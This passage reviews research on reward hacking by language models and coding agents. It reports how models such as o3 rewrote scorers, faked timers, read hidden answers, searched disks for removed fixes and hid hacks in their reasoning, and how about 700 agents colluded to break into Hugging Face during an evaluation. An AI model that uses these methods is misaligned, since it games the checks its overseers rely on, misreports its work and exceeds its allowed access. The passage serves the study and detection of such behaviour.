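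These rewards are open to different exploits than a learned reward model is. Longer answers, lists and legal jargon can raise a reward model's score, but they don't help code pass a unit test. In RLHF the policy only writes text, whereas a coding agent may work on the same machine as the tests. *SimHack* (2026) studies two such loopholes. In one set of 992 programming problems, the model can rewrite the tests. In another set of 950, it can see example tests in the prompt and write code that returns the expected outputs without computing them.

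A pass-or-fail reward also has a maximum, so it can't produce the enormous scores that cause catastrophic Goodhart. A reward based on a measured quantity such as speed lacks this protection.

### The first reports

In February 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues reported that reasoning models cheated when told to beat a strong chess program. In March, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported on monitoring reasoning models for misbehaviour. Based on OpenAI's work, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, warns that training a model not to exploit a task can lead it to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

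METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) concentrates on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote code that returned the answer the scorer had already computed. It also interfered with the timer, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly. In other runs, o3 changed how the scorer compared answers or replaced the scorer with one that always gave full marks.

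METR found the cases in two ways. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. Where they found cheating, they read every run on that task and also found many failed attempts to cheat. On HCAST, a set of software tasks, scores can't exceed 1, so high scores don't stand out. A second language model flagged suspicious runs instead, and people reviewed them.

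When METR tried both methods on runs by an older model, each missed cases that the other caught. Both found the same two cases, the second model alone found two more, and the search for high scores alone found one. If the methods missed cases independently, a standard estimate of the total would be 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found. But both could easily miss the same subtle cases, and METR thinks its counts may be far too low.

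METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST and about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench. METR suggests the difference could arise because RE-Bench lets the model see the whole scoring function, though RE-Bench tasks may also be harder.

The systems in these cases knew more about what people intended than those in the older ones. The agent that drove a boat in circles in Coast Runners had no concept of a race, but when METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, o3 answered no all ten times. A reader of Krakovna's list had objected that "gaming" and "hack" imply that a system knows its behavior is unintended, and for o3 that implication is sometimes fair. On other tasks, though, o3 consistently said that it had done what the user wanted.

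METR also had trouble deciding what to count. In one task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have taught the habit, but said it might not be cheating. The model receives no reward during METR's tests, so these cases show what it learned earlier rather than the effect of optimizing these scores.

In October 2025, METR released its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors*, a collection of transcripts that people had checked, so that developers could test automatic monitors against known cases. It includes hacks that arose unprompted, hacks that researchers asked for, and harmless runs for comparison.

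### TRACE

Categories existed before there were many agent transcripts to put in them. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, sorted behaviour in games, simulated robots and other small environments into six categories:

- specification gaming
- reward tampering
- proxy optimization
- objective misalignment
- exploitation patterns (use of bugs in the environment)
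- wireheading (a system's interference with its own reward processing)

The examples still include the racing boat. Proxy optimization is the category closest to a Goodhart effect. The detector for it checks whether the correlation between the proxy and the true objective falls, so it can work only where somebody measures both.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) extended this scheme to code in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Their collection, TRACE, has 54 types of hack, grouped by what each one targets.

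| Target | Examples |
|---|---|
| The tests | Weakening or deleting tests; recognizing test inputs; covering only the tested cases |
| The solution's code | Badly structured code; needless inefficiency; padding with comments |
| Information sources | Taking hints from file names; searching for the solution online |
| The running system | Altering shared data; exploiting the timing of a test |

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the examples. It was given a type of hack, could search the web for ideas, and generated an entire work session, including the user's messages and every tool's output. Three software engineers then judged whether each session was realistic and whether it contained a hack, and accepted about 81%. The final collection has 517 sessions, 249 of them harmless.

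This method gives every type some coverage, but it doesn't show which hacks occur in practice. TRACE also includes types that Krakovna's rule would have excluded as merely poor solutions. Writing tangled or slow code, for example, doesn't necessarily raise an agent's score. Deshpande and colleagues tested language models as detectors, which often classified such code as bad engineering rather than hacking, even with a more explicit prompt. The researchers counted these classifications as errors, but they could also mean that the category is too broad.

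### Terminal Wrench

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, started from tasks instead of categories. While reviewing a benchmark for command-line agents, they noticed that an agent could pass more than 15% of the automatic checks without doing the task as intended. They then tested 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks.

Bercovich and colleagues prompted the agents to look for ways to pass the check without solving the task as intended. They ran more than 40,000 trials, and a language model sorted the results into serious exploits, minor hacks, honest solutions and failures. This left 395 candidate tasks. After further trials, automatic classification and manual spot checks, they confirmed 331 as hackable. The collection contains 3,632 hacks by three models and 2,352 honest runs for comparison.

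Unlike Krakovna's list, this collection has a denominator, and about 18% of the tasks proved hackable. That figure measures the share of checks a determined agent can defeat, not how often agents cheat unprompted. Even with the prompt, one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, solved the task honestly in 42% of its second-stage trials.

Bercovich and colleagues sorted the hacks into eleven categories. Many hacks belong to more than one.

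| What the agent did | Hacks |
|---|---|
| Passed the tests with code that does no real work | 2,243 |
| Fabricated the expected output | 1,071 |
| Followed the letter of the instructions but not their purpose | 849 |
| Read the checking code or the answers | 529 |
| Replaced or altered system programs or libraries | 428 |
| Used a trivially simple method that happened to pass | 339 |
| Changed shared data indirectly | 322 |
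| Added unused code to satisfy an automatic inspection | 312 |
| Manipulated timers, counters or scores | 236 |
| Weakened security while reporting compliance | 80 |
| Presented the exploit as legitimate | 38 |

The most frequent hack appeared in 62% of the runs and requires no access to the checker, only a check that accepts empty work. The last category might be more common among agents that had not been invited to cheat, because they had more reason to justify themselves.

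The collection also shows how much a language model judge relies on the agent's reasoning to detect hacks. The judge rated how suspicious each run looked, with the threshold set so that it flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the reasoning, but 44% when it saw just the commands and their results.

### RH-Detect

By 2026 there were many such collections, and each used its own labels. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, merged eleven of them, including MALT, TRACE and Terminal Wrench, into one format with 92,761 rows. They use six categories:

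- *Output style gaming* exploits superficial features such as length or keywords.
- *Sycophancy* means agreeing with the user whatever the facts.
- *Evaluation gaming* passes a check without a real solution.
- *Environment exploitation* alters the surroundings in which the check runs.
- *Reward tampering* changes the code that calculates the reward.
- *Deception* hides what the model did or how it got its result.

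The collection contains far fewer incidents than its total suggests. About 72% of the rows are multiple-choice questions, where the "hack" is one of the printed answers. Some of these questions come from a 2024 collection by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. Terminal Wrench supplies 15,905 of the 24,528 rows with free-form responses, but 7,264 of those are copies of its hacks with the reasoning rewritten or removed.

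Quan and colleagues kept each source's labels or derived labels from the source by fixed rules, without judging the cases again. People had reviewed the cases in TRACE and MALT, language models had judged most or all of the cases in several other sources, and one set of 1,605 responses had no recorded verification. Quan and colleagues warn that a source may look difficult for detectors only because its labels are less reliable.

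Merging the labels also produced inconsistencies. In one source, agents remove a check from the test file to pass an arithmetic game, which RH-Detect classes as reward tampering, but it classes rewriting a test file in TRACE as evaluation gaming. The definition of environment exploitation includes changing a test's time limit, but TRACE lists this under test modification, so RH-Detect classes it as evaluation gaming too. Differences between categories in RH-Detect may therefore partly reflect which source the cases came from.

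Quan and colleagues tested language models as detectors on six of the sources. The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, which contain long sessions with tools, than on the other four sources. The six sources also differ in length, tasks and labelling, so the experiment doesn't identify the cause of the gap.

### Hacks that nobody asked for

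Most of these collections rely on hacks that researchers requested or wrote themselves, partly because natural ones are hard to gather. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that carry out AI research. The agents rarely hacked rewards when their instructions prohibited it, and the cases that did occur were of only a few types, such as making up results or choosing a favourable random seed. The researchers therefore drew up a taxonomy and inserted hacks into ordinary transcripts, which produced a benchmark of 41 natural cases and 128 artificial ones. METR had found that similar instructions made almost no difference to o3 on one of its tasks, so observations of one model may not hold for later ones.

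Two papers avoid depending on requested hacks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts of people's ordinary work with coding agents. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents realistic tasks and looks for hacks in command logs and file changes. Because its scoring rules are strict, some of the exploits it records received no credit. These exploits are evidence of what the agent tried to do, but they aren't Goodhart effects, because the proxy never rose.

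### The Hugging Face incident

The largest natural case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that required them to exploit weaknesses in software. Some agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

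Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible, which the benchmark's designers had not intended. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", rather than by stealing answers. The agents already had a way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them legitimately. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents were working against a proxy that existed only in their beliefs about the scorer.

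Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) confirms that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn how the scorer worked. Other reasons were to get solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared computers and credentials. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

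### Sorting by target instead of cause

Krakovna's spreadsheet had no column for categories, though her 2020 article discussed its examples according to what was wrong with the specification. The Goodhart taxonomy sorts failures into four kinds by why the proxy diverges from the goal. TRACE, Terminal Wrench and RH-Detect sort mainly by what the system tampered with or how it got past the check. None of the three cites the Goodhart taxonomy, although Terminal Wrench cites Krakovna's article.

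Sorting hacks by target has practical advantages. A reviewer can see from a transcript that an agent changed a test file, without measuring the true objective at several levels of optimization. The engineers who reviewed TRACE agreed slightly more on the type of hack (0.82) than on whether there was one (0.78), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The target also suggests a repair, such as protecting the test files or hiding the answers. In TRACE, the target was also related to how easily a hack was detected, since language models identified tampering with tests much more reliably than misuse of information or style.

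However, these categories do not predict the effect of more optimization. Code that returns memorized answers to the visible tests is causal Goodhart if correct code normally causes the tests to pass and the agent has produced the pass directly. It could be extremal if such programs are rare among ordinary solutions and appear only under strong selection, or adversarial if the agent means to mislead whoever set the tests. TRACE would give the causal and extremal cases the same label, although the problem should disappear in the causal case when agents cannot see the tests and grow in the extremal case as developers select more strongly.

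Terminal Wrench's category for trivial methods that happen to pass raises a similar problem. If an agent submitted such a method in good faith, the failure would be close to regressional Goodhart, because the agent got lucky on a noisy test. But Terminal Wrench's prompt told agents to look for a way around the task, so the same code counts as an exploit. The new catalogues can include regressional cases, which the 2018 list could hardly do, but they provide no way to distinguish them from the other kinds.

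The catalogues include transcripts of agents' reasoning, which the 2022 curves lacked. These transcripts give some information about what an agent is trying to achieve, which is needed to recognize adversarial Goodhart. The ExploitGym agents wrote openly about tricking the scorer, but the goal they described was a passing score, which is the proxy itself. Garrabrant's adversary exploits the proxy to reach a separate goal, and METR's findings do not show that these agents had one.

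## Can the rate of reward hacking be predicted?

In small training experiments, researchers have predicted which exploit a model will learn first and roughly when that exploit will dominate the model's behavior. Rates for finished models are harder to predict, because the same model can cheat on most of the tasks in one test and almost none in another.

### Ways to count hacks

To measure the rate of reward hacking, researchers need to know how many opportunities a model had to cheat and have a reliable way to tell a hack from an honest pass. Each of METR's two methods for finding hacks missed some. Newer studies use tasks designed so that a program can do most of the checking.

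*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted exploits in text-based games. For instance, an agent playing Wordle could also browse a few files, one of which contained the answer, and the software recorded a hack whenever the agent opened that file. These records are reliable but omit any exploits that nobody planted, so the resulting rate is a lower bound.

The tests in ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) contradict the written specification, so any program that passes must violate the specification. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Countdown-Code* that frontier models cheated on up to 76% of ImpossibleBench's realistic tasks. Some of these passes may be less dishonest than they look, since a programmer who sees a test contradict the specification could reasonably guess that the test is right.

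In their own experiment, Khalifa and colleagues compare the training reward with an exact check of the true objective. A model must combine several numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes the expression in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both files, so it can change the target or make the test always pass. A separate program checks the answer against the original puzzle, and its result is never used in training. A hack is an answer that passes the test but fails this check.

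*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) counts a program as a hack only if it contains one of three known tricks, passes an exploitable test and fails a more secure one. One of the tricks is to end the test early with a signal that means success. This rule excludes honest mistakes, but it also excludes programs that memorize the expected answers, and some of the models wrote such programs.

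### What makes hacking more common

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of which do not involve coding. In one, a customer service agent must send every customer a link for rating its performance. The hack rate in this setting is how much more often the agent leaves out the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one. In another, the file that describes one of the agent's tasks is empty, and the agent games the check if it makes up an answer without saying so.

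Every frontier model the study tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. This ranking is out of date because companies have since released newer models, but the study also tested what changes the rate.

Reinforcement learning had the clearest effect. In each of four pairs of open models, the later model had received additional reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and gamed specifications more often. The relative increase ranged from 32% to 170% across the pairs. It averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Greater ability explains some of the increase, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to have a chance to cheat.

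Giving a model more room to reason had a weaker effect. All six models with high and low reasoning settings cheated more on average with the high setting, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one case where more reasoning reduced cheating. The two Claude models cheated at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it.

Telling models not to use the specific exploit reduced cheating in all of them except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The instruction almost eliminated invalid sales by a sales agent but had a much smaller effect in the coding settings. A developer can give such an instruction only after learning about the exploit, so the benefit would probably be smaller in practice.

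Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested this limitation with newer coding agents. For each of 89 command-line tasks, they put the solution and the tests in an extra folder and recorded whether the agent opened them. The table shows the percentage of runs with a hack. Each percentage is based on 85 to 89 completed runs.

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid hacks | Warned of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
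|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

A general request to avoid hacks roughly halved the hacking rate for four of the models, but Gemini's rate rose. More specific instructions worked better, although GLM-5.2 once reasoned that a ban on reading the folder did not cover running the programs inside it.

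The first column may overstate deliberate cheating, because the folder's readme file describes the contents but does not forbid opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

Harder tasks also led to more hacking, both on these command-line tasks and in the earlier games. For example, when Roth and colleagues allowed fewer guesses in Wordle, most models opened the forbidden files or exploited a planted bug more often.

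The code an agent sees also affects how often it hacks. Hu and colleagues gave agents programs written for other tasks by a model that had learned to hack. Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 51.5% of its own submissions when it had three such programs to refer to, and in 84.9% when it had ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1% in both cases. An agent may therefore hack much less often when it works alone than when it works in a team.

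### Do rates carry over to other tests?

A model's rate of reward hacking on one test is a poor predictor of its rate on another. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two other benchmarks, with 100 samples each. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, but on no more than 2% in EvilGenie, another test of coding agents. GLM-5.2 hacked the most of the four on the command-line tasks and the least on ImpossibleBench.

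The games gave similarly uneven results. Across twelve models and four kinds of exploit, the average rate was 17.2%, but models differed in which exploits they used, which a single average for each model doesn't show. For example, o3 opened the hidden solution in 29.1% of its trials and never read its opponent's instructions, while GLM-5.1 opened the solution in 10% and read the opponent's instructions in 60%.

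In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models still look for an answer when there is none to find. Nine models tried to fix 20 problems in Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large software projects. Gui blocked network access and removed later versions of the code from the project's history. On 18 of the 20 problems, at least one model searched for the answer, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Some looked for deleted versions in the project's internal storage, and others searched the whole disk.

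One of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.8, made almost no such attempts. More models tended to search on problems where success had varied more between runs. Gui treats this variation as a sign of difficulty.

The study doesn't give an overall rate. One would be hard to interpret because Gui chose problems hard enough to provoke cheating and counted some actions that honest programmers also take, such as listing installed software libraries. Gui attributes the searching to training environments that leaked their answers. That would explain why the searching continues in environments that don't leak answers, but the study did not observe any training.

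Uncertainty about how to score cheating can also make measurements of ability unreliable. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

### Which exploit comes first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which exploit a model would learn first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on math problems, with another language model judging its answers against the correct ones. Some judges accept answers with no mathematics in them, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns.

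Their prediction uses a quantity they call *exposure*:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts.

This is the expected number of rewards the pattern earns per step at the start of training. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that makes up 4% of responses and fools the judge half the time earns about 5.1 rewards per step. One that makes up 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The first should take over sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

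Policies learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit was the pattern with the highest exposure, but in only six was it also the pattern that fooled the judge most often. Exploitation also began sooner at higher exposures, after a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/exposure, as expected if a pattern needs a certain number of rewards to take over. If that number were 500, a pattern with an exposure of 5 would take 100 steps and one with an exposure of 10 would take 50. In practice, the first exploits had collected between 234 and 804 rewards.

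Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten further runs. In four runs, they blocked one pattern and correctly predicted the first exploit three times. In the other six, they correctly predicted the first exploit every time, and it always began within the time window they gave, but in the first half.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

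All the exploitation took place on hard problems, and the training algorithm helps explain why. GRPO compares eight responses to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted response receives a weight of

√[7(1 − q)/(8q)].

The weight of an accepted response is 1 − q, the amount by which its reward exceeds the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. The weight is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of the responses and about 0.7 when it accepts 65%. On a hard problem, fewer responses are correct, so the judge accepts fewer overall and each successful exploit changes the policy more.

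Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses matched any of the patterns, too few for an exploit to take hold in the 300 steps of training. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns to the data on which they first fine-tuned the policy. Exposure did not predict which pattern would replace the first exploit later in a run, because it describes only the starting policy.

### When hacking takes over

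Khalifa and colleagues found that a small share of hacks in the fine-tuning data can greatly increase a model's hacking after reinforcement learning. They had OpenAI's o4-mini solve about 16,000 of their number puzzles and kept the answers that passed the test, about 1.2% of which were hacks. After fine-tuning on these answers and then reinforcement learning, two of their models hacked more than 96% of the puzzles in the final evaluation. When they removed the hacks from the data for one of these models, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

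The starting share of hacks was not enough to predict the result. Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked after the same fine-tuning. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of hacks to 5%, 10% or 20% while keeping the amount of data fixed. Hacking started earlier with higher shares. One small model reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three shares, while another reached about 19% with the 5% share and roughly 50% with the 10% and 20% shares.

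*SimHack* also finds that the initial hacking rate does not determine the onset of hacking, which it defines as the first training step at which at least half the responses are hacks. Even with the same starting policy, changing the learning rate, the number of responses per problem or the order of the problems can greatly shift the onset. This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' result, because they compared patterns under one training recipe and also found that problem difficulty mattered.

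To predict the onset, the researchers behind SimHack built a simulator of training:

1. For each problem, the simulator stores the chance that the policy gives a correct answer, a hack or some other response.
2. It draws responses at random using these chances and scores them as GRPO would.
3. It then updates the chances. Rewarding a hack on one problem can also make hacks more likely on others, by amounts the simulator has estimated from real training runs.

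The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset for eight new recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The simulator's average error was 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each new recipe had an error of 23.5%, because onset varies a lot between runs.

They also used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, hacking began after almost twice as many steps, on average, with these orderings as with four standard ones. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. However, the simulator works only for exploits that the researchers already know how to detect, and only for new training recipes that use the same pool of problems.

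Another option is to look for warning signs during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) regularly probes a model as it trains and calculates a score from its responses. The score rises about 40 steps before the hacking rate does, and it predicts later hacking even when the current rate is low.

### Is this a law like the one from 2022?

These predictions share some of the features that made the 2022 curves useful. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before the runs, as Gao and colleagues did when they extended best-of-n to 60,000 draws. *SimHack* extrapolates to a model almost seven times larger than the one it learned from.

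Lyu and colleagues and *SimHack* predict when an exploit will take over, measured in training steps. Unlike the 2022 formulas, neither gives the true reward as a function of KL divergence. Because steps vary in size, a rule for one recipe doesn't necessarily apply to another.

True performance is also hard to predict from the onset of hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that with a pass-or-fail reward, the average reward is the share of correct responses plus the share of hacks. If 40% of responses are correct and 5% are hacks, the average reward is 0.45. It could double to 0.90 if correct responses rose to 60% and hacks to 30%, or if correct responses fell to 30% and hacks rose to 60%.

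Experiments differ on what happens to true performance as models learn to hack. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, it fell because some models gave up correct solutions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it improved at first and then levelled off, while the training score rose sharply. The training score came from a language model that checked each response against a list of criteria, and a panel of other models provided the reference score for true performance. Of the criteria that the first model newly marked as satisfied, the share that the panel rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

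For frontier models, it is uncertain whether reward hacking increases smoothly during reinforcement learning or jumps at certain points. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models only before and after this training, and they leave the question open.

### Have adversarial strategies broken the trends?

Gao and colleagues warned that their scaling laws might fail once models could actively manipulate the proxy. None of these experiments tests that warning. A test would require fitting a trend to weaker models and then checking it on a model known to have a goal of its own.

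Hu and colleagues trained four open models on coding problems for 500 steps, after the models had read documents about how the tests worked. All four learned to hack. In two of them, nearly all of the reasoning written alongside a hack omitted it or presented it as legitimate, compared with about 30% in the other two. The training had not rewarded them for hiding hacks. A simulator like SimHack learns from hacks that a program has already identified, so it would be less useful if hacks also became hard to detect in the code. But hiding a hack does not prove that a model has a separate goal, since these hacks still served to pass the tests.

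A broken trend would not prove it either. In three of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a pattern with lower exposure took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first exploit and had replaced it by the end of training. Once most responses used the first exploit, a pattern that fooled the judge more often could earn an above-average reward and spread. The prediction failed at that point, even though the policy was a small model repeating strings that the researchers had put in its training data.
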